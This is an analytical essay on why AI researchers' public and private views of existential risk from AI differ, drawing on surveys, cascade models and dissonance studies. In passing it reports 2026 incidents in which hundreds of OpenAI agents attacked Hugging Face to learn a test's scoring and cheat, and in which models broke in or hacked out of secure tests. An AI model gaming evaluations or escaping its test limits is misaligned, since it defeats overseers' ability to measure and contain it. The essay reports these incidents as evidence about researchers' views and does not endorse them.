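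The interviews are very weak evidence of how common such views are. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, explains that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that most who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. Palisade admits all this and says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. It had recorded 22 interviews but published only 12. Jeffrey Ladish, who later founded Palisade, was the only person in the series who had worked at Anthropic.

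Researchers who think the risk is negligible had little reason to agree to these interviews. By then they also had a new reason to keep quiet at work, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive had publicly sided with Coxon. If such researchers exist, the events of September would have made them harder to find.

### Whether the July incidents changed minds

A simple alternative to the threshold model is that researchers spoke up because they had become more frightened. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how a test was scored so that they could cheat. Nolan writes that this attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models spooked many researchers inside the labs.

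If the incidents changed their minds, researchers should report higher risk estimates or shorter timelines than before, and cite the incidents as a reason. Researchers who had only been waiting for others to speak out should instead report estimates they already held.

Christiano most clearly changed his mind. He had published his estimates for years, so he had not been withholding his views, but in September he said he now saw the danger in the very near term. Marks cited models that had hacked their way out of secure tests. Coxon called such attacks "warning shots". Coxon had read about the danger of superintelligence at school and worried about it at OpenAI, but he had assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary. A friend had tried without success to persuade him to give up pretraining work. One former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially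 vocal about safety. His account is mostly of growing alarm, but he also describes colleagues who were much more candid in private than in the press.

The case for a cascade rests largely on those colleagues. The timing of the September statements also supports it somewhat, since Hubinger and Marks both replied to Coxon within hours. Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo had left their companies when they gave their earlier warnings. Hubinger and Marks still had their jobs the next morning, and a nervous colleague would learn more about the risk of speaking from that than from another resignation. But the September cascade was mostly people reading the statements, and few researchers are known to have spoken out in turn. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, supported Coxon, as did others at several labs, but they were a tiny number compared with those who had signed in July.

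The hacks don't neatly explain the July letter either. Its signatories said they were concerned instead because the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Organising over a thousand people at four rival companies presumably takes weeks, so the work may well have started before the Hugging Face attack. Axios attributed the momentum to a summer of unsettling leaps in what models could do. On that account, the signatories were still responding to evidence, but not to a single incident.

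The two explanations are also compatible. In the third row of the table above, a scare makes each of the nine waiting researchers need one fewer companion, and the number who speak jumps from one to ten. The scare might have raised their private estimates only from 10% to 12%. An outside observer would see a tenfold increase in warnings and could easily conclude that the evidence had become ten times worse, or that only the fashion had changed. I don't think either cause alone explains the 2026 record. New evidence probably moved many researchers somewhat, and seeing colleagues speak safely then moved some of them further.

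Records from before July would distinguish the causes much better than the accounts people give now. Kuran observed that after a revolution, people who had gone along with the old regime claim they always opposed it. A researcher who says in late 2026 that she had been terrified for years may be telling the truth, but she has an obvious reason to remember it that way. An internal message she wrote in 2024 would be much stronger evidence, and the companies hold thousands of such messages.

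## How public positions can change private beliefs

A researcher who publicly plays down her fears about AI may gradually come to believe what she says. Her old messages might show whether her fears faded in this way or whether she hid them for years. People can talk themselves into a position, look harder for reasons to believe what suits them, or treat their colleagues' statements as evidence. A lab's average opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because different people now work there.

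### Believing what one argues

Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) reports the classic experiment on how public statements change private beliefs. Students at Stanford spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter asked some of them to tell the next participant, who was really his assistant, that the tasks were fun. He paid one group $1 and another group $20, which is over $200 in today's money. An interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

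Students who hadn't had to lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those who had lied for $20 rated them −0.05, and those who had lied for only $1 rated them +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together. In their view, a student paid $20 knew why he had lied, but one paid $1 had no good excuse and could ease the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting.

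If this explanation is right, a badly paid spokesman is more likely than a well-paid one to come to believe his own press releases. An employee whose manager orders him to write something reassuring should also be able to keep his real opinion, because the order explains why he wrote it. But each group in the experiment had only 20 students, after the researchers excluded 11 others who were suspicious, refused the money or told the assistant the truth.

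*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of the experiment, in which students write arguments against their own opinion and researchers vary how free they feel to refuse instead of how much they earn. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, and most labs asked them to argue for higher tuition fees at their own university. The experimenter reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told another group to begin. A third group wrote about other policies.

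Among students who wrote essays arguing for an unpopular policy, support for it rose by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale if they had been told they could refuse, and by 0.97 if they had simply been told to begin. Dissonance theory predicts a clear difference between these groups, but there was almost none. Support also rose by 0.47 points among students who wrote about something else, perhaps because it started so low that it had little room to fall. Arguing for the policy therefore added about half a point. The students who argued for it still firmly opposed it afterward, with an average score of about 2.6.

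Critics objected that the students who received a plain instruction still felt fairly free to refuse. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had reported the effect even though the participants who were meant to feel unfree felt freer than these students did. They agreed that one failed replication doesn't disprove dissonance theory, but they also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, the great majority of which had fewer than 25 people per group.

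The finding that has held up is that people who argue for a position move slightly towards it, whether or not they felt free to refuse. They may simply persuade themselves by thinking of arguments. The essay writers felt more uncomfortable than the other students, but those who felt worst tended to end up liking the policy least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort changes minds. Employees whose managers order them to argue for a position may therefore shift towards it more than the 1959 experiment implied.

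Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, which assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debate started, debaters were more likely to believe facts that suited their side and more confident that it had the better case. The effect was only about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had listened to their opponents for an hour. Offering ten times as much money for accurate answers made no clear difference. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but not about the strength of their case.

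Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI researchers, who choose their sides rather than being assigned them at random. If the effect carries over, it should be strongest among people who argue in public, such as executives who testify, communications staff who write reassuring posts and campaigners who warn of extinction every week. A researcher who keeps quiet because of a contract has no arguments to rehearse, so she would probably keep her opinion. The experiments found small changes within minutes or hours, so it is unclear whether ten years of interviews would multiply the change or whether the first few would produce most of it.

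Debaters who believed in the side they had drawn also got higher scores. An organisation that promotes its most convincing speakers will therefore tend to promote believers. An audience impressed by their conviction can't tell whether they had it before they took the job.

### Wanting to believe

People can also favour a conclusion without arguing for it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguished between wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer. Wanting to be right generally makes people think more carefully, although it doesn't remove every bias. People who want a particular answer search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and they feel objective because they don't notice what they failed to look for. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember her good marks more easily than her bad ones.

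Kunda thought people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". In her account, they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they abandon the conclusion they want if they can't.

People can justify a wide range of beliefs about existential risk from AI. A student who fails every exam will struggle to keep believing she is brilliant, but the evidence on AI risk is less decisive. A researcher who wants the danger to be remote can point out that it has never happened and that models still make silly mistakes. A researcher who wants her career in AI safety to matter can point to models that have deceived their testers and to companies racing one another. Both can also find clever people who agree with them.

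It is hard to prove that motives shaped a particular person's belief. Kunda described an old objection that people may draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. An engineer who has watched AI fall short of people's hopes for 20 years would expect that to continue, whatever he wanted.

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio examined his own case in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began his research career in 1986 and seldom thought about how others might misuse his work. In about 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman machines. Bengio wrote that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't taken in what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking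 the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

He also had reasons for his old view that were common in the field. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he doubted that anyone could design safety measures for machines nobody yet knew how to build.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its successes. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these models lacked, and he began to think the remaining gap was small. He changed his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He told TIME it was like thinking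 all his life that he had acted well, then hearing that he had been "building a bomb".

Bengio was describing his own earlier thinking after he had changed his position. People who change their minds often remember their old arguments as excuses, while LeCun, who still finds some of the same arguments convincing, would presumably call them good ones. Bengio's account also can't be used to separate the influence of his motives from that of the evidence, because until late 2022 he had strong reasons to hope his work was harmless and AI systems did look harmless.

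It is better evidence about why he changed his mind. His new view was painful, it cast doubt on his life's work, and he adopted it after seeing AI abilities that anyone with an internet connection could check. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Wishful thinking should therefore have pulled him back towards his old opinion. His warnings have since given him much more influence with governments, so he may now have something to lose by becoming less worried. He himself suspected that biases were still affecting his judgment.

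Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, has described a smaller change. He used to argue for concentrating on the immediate harms of AI, and doubted that the industry would ever build systems powerful enough to damage civilisation by themselves. According to Reporter.gr, which relays the Washington Post, models that reason through problems and agents that can operate a computer have made him less confident of that view. He now thinks that unruly independent agents could appear within a year or two, but that predictions of human extinction still go too far. He is less likely to have been just following fashion, because he cites specific evidence and limits how far he changes his view.

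The best-known accounts of this kind come from people who became more worried. Alex Turner, who had published influential work on why AI systems might seek power, is a partial exception. His 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* was mostly about faulty reasoning in the field, and much less about why anyone had wanted to believe it. In September 2026, he supported Jacob Coxon's warning.

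The true counterpart to Bengio's account would be an essay by a safety researcher who admitted that he kept believing in the danger because his salary, friends and sense of purpose depended on it. Many people may be able to write one, but someone who stops worrying about extinction can quietly change jobs, and newspapers have little interest in such changes of mind. The shortage of famous examples is therefore no evidence that only optimists deceive themselves.

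### Taking colleagues' word for it

Even a researcher with no preference either way has to decide how much to trust her colleagues. Trusting them somewhat is usually sensible, but it can lead sensible people to mislead one another. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called the result an information cascade.

Suppose 100 researchers take turns announcing whether a danger is serious. Each starts out thinking the chances are even, and has privately collected some evidence, which points to the truth 70% of the time. They announce their conclusions but not their evidence. The danger is in fact serious, but the first two researchers both have misleading evidence, which has a 9% chance of happening, and they announce that the danger isn't serious.

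The third researcher's evidence suggests that the danger is serious. But she knows that each colleague's evidence was as good as hers, so she has two reports against one. She correctly calculates a 70% chance that the danger is not serious, and says so. The fourth researcher learns nothing from this, because the third would have said the same thing whatever she had found. He therefore also has two reports against one, at best, and joins the others. So does everyone after him. About 69 of the last 98 researchers have evidence that the danger is real, and all 98 announce that it isn't. (The example assumes that anyone with evenly balanced information goes by her own evidence.)

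In the threshold model, people hide a belief until enough others have spoken, whereas people in a cascade say what they believe. The third researcher has come to think that the danger is probably not serious, so a promise of anonymity would not change her answer. Sharing the evidence would change it, because 100 people who pooled their evidence would almost certainly notice that most of it suggested the danger was serious.

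People are more likely to misjudge what their colleagues believe when some of them stay silent. Suppose 40 people in a department of 100 are worried about extinction, but only 4 of them ever say so, while 18 of the other 60 say the idea is silly. A new student who listens to these 22 people will think that fewer than one in five of her colleagues are worried, when in fact two in five are. In another department only 10 people are worried, but they all talk about it constantly, and only 5 of the other 90 openly disagree. A student there will hear from twice as many worried people as sceptics. If both students respect their colleagues' judgment, they will end up with different private beliefs, even though contracts, funding and embarrassment may have influenced which colleagues spoke up.

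Bengio recommends giving some weight to every view that is consistent with the facts, which is good advice for one person. But the estimate of existential risk that Geoffrey Hinton usually gives already takes other people's opinions into account, so a student who averages it with the estimates of Hinton's colleagues counts the colleagues' opinions twice.

The published risk estimates are also suspiciously similar. Hinton, Dario Amodei, Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger have all given estimates that start at 10%. They may have reached these figures separately, or 10% may have become the customary way of saying that the risk is far too high. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing their reasoning. According to Reporter.gr, Sara Hooker, who runs an AI start-up and used to work at Google DeepMind, asked where the 10% came from and complained that much of this talk lacked precision.

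People can also defer to a group because of its record of correct predictions. Nathan Lambert, a former senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, didn't take Amodei's prediction that AI would take over the work of software engineers seriously. Now AI writes Lambert's code, and he credits the safety community with remarkable foresight about technology. He added that being right about recent trends doesn't make people right about more speculative predictions, and he saw something of a god complex in those who had been right for a decade and built hugely successful companies. His distinction is sensible, because a correct forecast about programming is evidence of skill at forecasting what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would try to kill anyone.

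### Who joins and who leaves

A group's average belief can change a lot even if no member changes their mind. Suppose two labs each employ 100 researchers. In each, 50 are worried and put the chance of extinction at 30%, and 50 are relaxed and put it at 2%. Lab A then releases a model that many of its worried staff consider unsafe. Twenty of them resign and join Lab B, and 20 relaxed researchers from Lab B replace them at Lab A.

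| | Worried staff | Relaxed staff | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab before | 50 | 50 | 16% |
| Lab A after | 30 | 70 | 10.4% |
| Lab B after | 70 | 30 | 21.6% |

The average estimate at Lab B is now about twice that at Lab A, but no one has changed their estimate, and the average across the two labs is still 16%. A journalist who visited both might wrongly conclude that Lab A had made its researchers complacent, or that Lab B had frightened them.

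Some of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic probably arose this way. According to Reporter.gr, researchers connected with the AI safety movement helped found both companies, and the movement's ideas were central to their origins. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned after complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and he soon joined Anthropic. Each such move raises the average level of worry among Anthropic's staff and lowers it among OpenAI's.

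An AI lab employee's fears about AI can predate the job, as Hubinger's did. In 2022, three years after leaving university, he was working for a little-known nonprofit and told an audience that he expected a certain kind of AI system to simply murder people if it believed it could. In September 2026, as the head of a team at Anthropic, he gave a similar warning that drew tens of millions of views. Anthropic gave him a far larger audience and perhaps reasons to keep his opinion. Sam Altman also called superhuman machines a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI existed.

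People who think language models are overhyped are unlikely to apply to a frontier lab, and so are people who think building superintelligence is unforgivable. Most of those who do apply expect AI to become very powerful and think it acceptable, or even necessary, to help build it. Lab employees are therefore a poor sample of expert opinion on how large the danger is, and a much worse one on whether the labs should stop.

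Selection can also change what people believe. A recruit with no firm opinion will mostly meet worried colleagues at Lab B and relaxed ones at Lab A. After a year, her estimate of the risk may have moved towards theirs. The labs would then differ partly because of whom they hired and partly because of what those people said to one another.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. All three have had much the same evidence about AI. But Hinton's own impression is that the existential threat is more than 50% likely, Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, and LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero.

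LeCun's views suited his employer, Meta, which wanted light regulation, but the timing doesn't fit a similar explanation for Bengio and Hinton. Bengio was a university professor both before and after he changed his mind. Hinton became alarmed while Google was still paying him, and left partly so that he could talk about it freely.

Technical judgment explains more of these researchers' beliefs about AI risk than their public positions do. Bengio had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked some of the ingredients of deliberate reasoning. When GPT-4 got better at reasoning without them, he concluded that the gap between AI and human intelligence was smaller than he had thought. LeCun concluded from the same models that they had no real grasp of the physical world and couldn't plan properly, so making them bigger would not produce human-level intelligence. Hinton was struck by how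 quickly copies of a digital model can share everything they learn. People have to talk to one another, and Bengio notes that speech carries only about 39 bits a second. For this reason, Hinton thinks a machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it.

Disagreement about language models can't explain the whole gap, however. LeCun also expects machines to outperform people eventually, so if he is right about the models, the danger might just arrive later. His confidence also depends on believing that engineers will give such machines safe goals and fix problems as they appear, as they did with jet engines. Bengio concluded from his reading that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Experiments on today's models provide only indirect evidence about which of them is right, so motives and temperament could greatly influence what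 each of them believes.

Bengio uses the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi to illustrate differences of temperament. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. He thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. AI researchers may differ in the same way. Some distrust any long argument not backed by data, and call a risk negligible when a colleague with the same information calls it 5%. But Bengio presumably had much the same temperament in 2021 as in 2023, so temperament doesn't explain why his opinion changed.

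We can't learn much from the two-to-one split among the three, though people often treat it as a vote that the worried side won. Three people are far too few, and their opinions aren't fully independent, since Bengio credits an argument of Hinton's. However, Bengio had already signed the letter calling for a pause before Hinton gave the talk that Bengio cites.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded his own AI company. If he had been hiding a fear of AI to please Meta, he could then have admitted it, as people expected Hinton to do when he left Google. He remained unconvinced of the danger, which is strong evidence that his reassurances were sincere.

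LeCun kept his view after leaving Meta, but that is weak evidence that Meta never influenced him. A belief that someone forms over a decade at a company, and defends in hundreds of interviews, can easily persist after they leave. LeCun would also find it embarrassing to admit that he had been wrong for so long, and it will be easier for his new company to raise money if investors agree with him that language models are a dead end. But he was already saying that at Meta while it spent billions of dollars on them, so he held this opinion before the new company existed and was evidently willing to contradict his employer about its most expensive project.

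## What surveys reveal about researchers' private views

Most AI researchers never give an interview or sign an open letter, so their views on existential risk don't appear in the public record. Anonymous surveys reach some of them and are the closest thing to a measurement of what researchers privately believe.

An anonymous survey lets a researcher answer without worrying about annoying her manager, funder or friends, as long as she trusts the organisers to keep her answers secret. But if she has talked herself into a comfortable opinion over the years, she will report it sincerely. She may also answer strategically, knowing that newspapers will report the results, and give a high risk estimate to help the case for regulation or a low one to hurt it. The results also depend on who responds, who runs the survey and how they word the questions.

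### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace runs, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times.

| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

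*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 5% probability in the 2016 survey was for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Later rounds of the survey kept that question and added others about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

AI Impacts published the newest round of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed the people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across all versions of the question, 51% of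 researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

These researchers answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and 21 months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so they could not have adjusted their answers to fit the mood of 2026. A great many published researchers already thought the risk was substantial. However, few of the people who spoke out in September 2026 are likely to have been in the sample, so the answers don't show what those people had believed.

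The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in responses, because people asked for a probability like this tend to choose round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10%, and few answer 7%. If 51% of respondents say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two in a hundred then move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024, just over half did. The response rate had also fallen by a third, so some of the change may have come from who answered.

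### How wording changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing this outcome, 10% when it was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, and 5% when it was about AI advances causing it within 100 years.

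Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. People often judge an event more likely when a question describes how it could happen, which probably explains the difference. A journalist could truthfully have reported either number as the view of AI researchers.

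Researchers are just as inconsistent about when AI will arrive. In the 2024 round, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to take over every occupation.

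The questions also group human extinction with outcomes in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost all power. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Summarizing the results as "AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" is therefore misleading.

People who say 5% may also mean something much smaller. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the question first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that people who meant a tiny probability would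 presumably have entered 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't.

Her reply is good, but the experiment is still a problem for using surveys to uncover hidden beliefs. If AI researchers reacted the same way, many of them would have no firm estimate to conceal.

### Who answers and who asks

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023, and 90% in 2024, did not reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the 2023 survey to effective altruism and objected to the framing of the extinction question. If worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey by an organisation that shares their concern, the results will overstate how worried the field is.

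In 2024, 51% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, only 34% of everyone invited would hold it. That would still be a third of the field, but newspapers could no longer say that half of AI researchers held this view.

Grace thinks the bias is small for several reasons. AI Impacts' invitation to its 2023 survey described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but of the question pages they could see before having to answer, only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the last extinction question had all been the least worried researchers, the median would still have been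 5%.

Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only about 10% said it had been a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who came from the safety community. Researchers who had given it little or very little thought still had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so that figure clearly wasn't the result of worried activists answering the survey in large numbers.

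However, a respondent who chose the option saying she "can't remember thinking about" smarter-than-human machines probably had no private estimate of their dangers before the survey. Her answer of 5% is an honest first reaction. It is evidence against the claim that only enthusiasts take the risk seriously, but very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

AI Impacts also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher risk estimates, so their under-representation would have reduced the survey's overall risk estimates. In 2024 AI Impacts let non-respondents explain why they hadn't taken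 part, and two of the twelve who did so said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods published in April 2026, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since the people who build a technology tend to believe in it. Such optimism could make them expect powerful AI sooner, and so worry more, or trust engineers to keep it safe.

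Grace denies that AI Impacts has adjusted its survey to please funders. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. That is a convincing answer to a charge of cheating, but money is easy to find because some donors already think AI might be catastrophic. Donors who considered the idea silly would presumably have paid for a survey about something else. The funding may therefore explain why researchers have been asked this question four times, even if it has not influenced their answers.

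AI Impacts noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that Zhang and colleagues had asked a similar but not identical question and found a lower median, 2%. Either the wording or the sample could account for the difference.

### The greatest worry and the likeliest disaster

In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. Sceptics can cite this figure to support their case, just as campaigners can cite the AI Impacts median.

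Grace thinks the London survey used weaker methods. Its response rate was 4%, she could find no attempt to measure bias from non-response, and the organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms. She runs the rival survey, so she isn't neutral, but her points about response rates are easy to check. The problems she describes don't explain a difference this large, but both results could be accurate.

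Two surveys can give different impressions of the same researchers' views on extinction, even if everyone answers honestly and nobody changes their mind. For example, 100 researchers might all think there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity this century and a 90% chance that fabricated videos will damage an election in the next five years. If a survey asks for the probability of extinction, the median is 10%. If another asks for their greatest worry, nearly all of them may mention the videos, because that threat is more likely, more immediate and already in the news, while three might mention extinction.

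In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers rated how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years. About 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, and 77% about the large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, although half of the sample put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

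| Question | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| What worries you most about AI? | 3% name existential risk | University College London |
| How concerning is a powerful AI with badly chosen goals? | 46% say substantially or extremely | AI Impacts, 2024 |
| How likely is extinction or severe disempowerment? | 51% say at least 10% | AI Impacts, 2024 |

Still, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so anyone who fully believed in it ought to find it hard to worry more about fake videos. The ranking suggests that many respondents don't firmly believe the 10% figure and use it to mean that they can't rule extinction out. Some may also have taken the London question to be about problems they could act on, or ones that come up in their work.

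A panel of specialists in AI risk was almost as divided about which risks to prioritize. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025. When they chose their top three concerns, no more than 27% of them picked any one risk. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Losses of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than extinction.

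The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with someone famous. Seeing reasons as well as conclusions makes an information cascade less likely, though the experts could still all be persuaded by the same bad argument.

### Whether researchers secretly want to slow down

In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused the AI safety community of privately wanting AI development to stop but not saying so. If that were true of AI researchers in general, a large majority should favor a slowdown in anonymous surveys.

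In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Since half of the respondents put the existential risk at 10% or more, quite a few must have seen a serious danger but still not wanted a slower pace. They may have thought that a slowdown would fail, or that the benefits were worth the risk.

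More safety research is far more popular than slower AI development, with 72% of the 2024 sample in favour of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey. But that study used a broad definition of safety that included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose. Researchers also have nothing to lose by agreeing to this, whereas slower development might put them out of work.

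Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October, which allows a rough check on whether the events of September 2026 changed many minds. Almost 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The margin of error for a sample that small is nearly 10 points either way, so support could easily be unchanged from the 34% found in December 2024. Cybernews also worded its question differently and recruited its own sample. We can conclude only that the poll shows no sign of a large shift in opinion.

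### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to learn why they disagree so much, as well as how much. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms.

Beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off if it misbehaves, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that companies should build human-level AI soon. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

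The views in these bundles are less closely linked than the phrase "two world views" suggests. Across Field's whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, just as a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want her colleagues to look out for it.

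The finding that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety is based on how well respondents knew the technical terms on Field's list. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

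Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain much of the scepticism, as Field suggests, but learning about them may not be what makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Friends, temperament or a first job could also lead someone both to learn the terms and to worry. Similarly, someone who studied theology would be more likely than average both to know about the Trinity and to believe in it, but this wouldn't show that atheists disbelieve because they haven't read enough.

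The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. A good part of this correlation could come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried about the risks. Most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study.

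Field ran a small test of whether reading changes minds. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation by a famous computer scientist should perhaps have raised concern more. But the test doesn't refute Field's explanation, because five minutes of reading is very little compared with the years that safety researchers spend on these ideas.

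### Company staff and academics

If employers strongly influenced what researchers believe, anonymous surveys should find a gap between researchers at companies and those at universities. The available comparisons show no large gap. In 2023 AI Impacts found a median estimate of existential risk of at least 5% in both groups. In Field's survey, industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. Safety researchers averaged 1.57.

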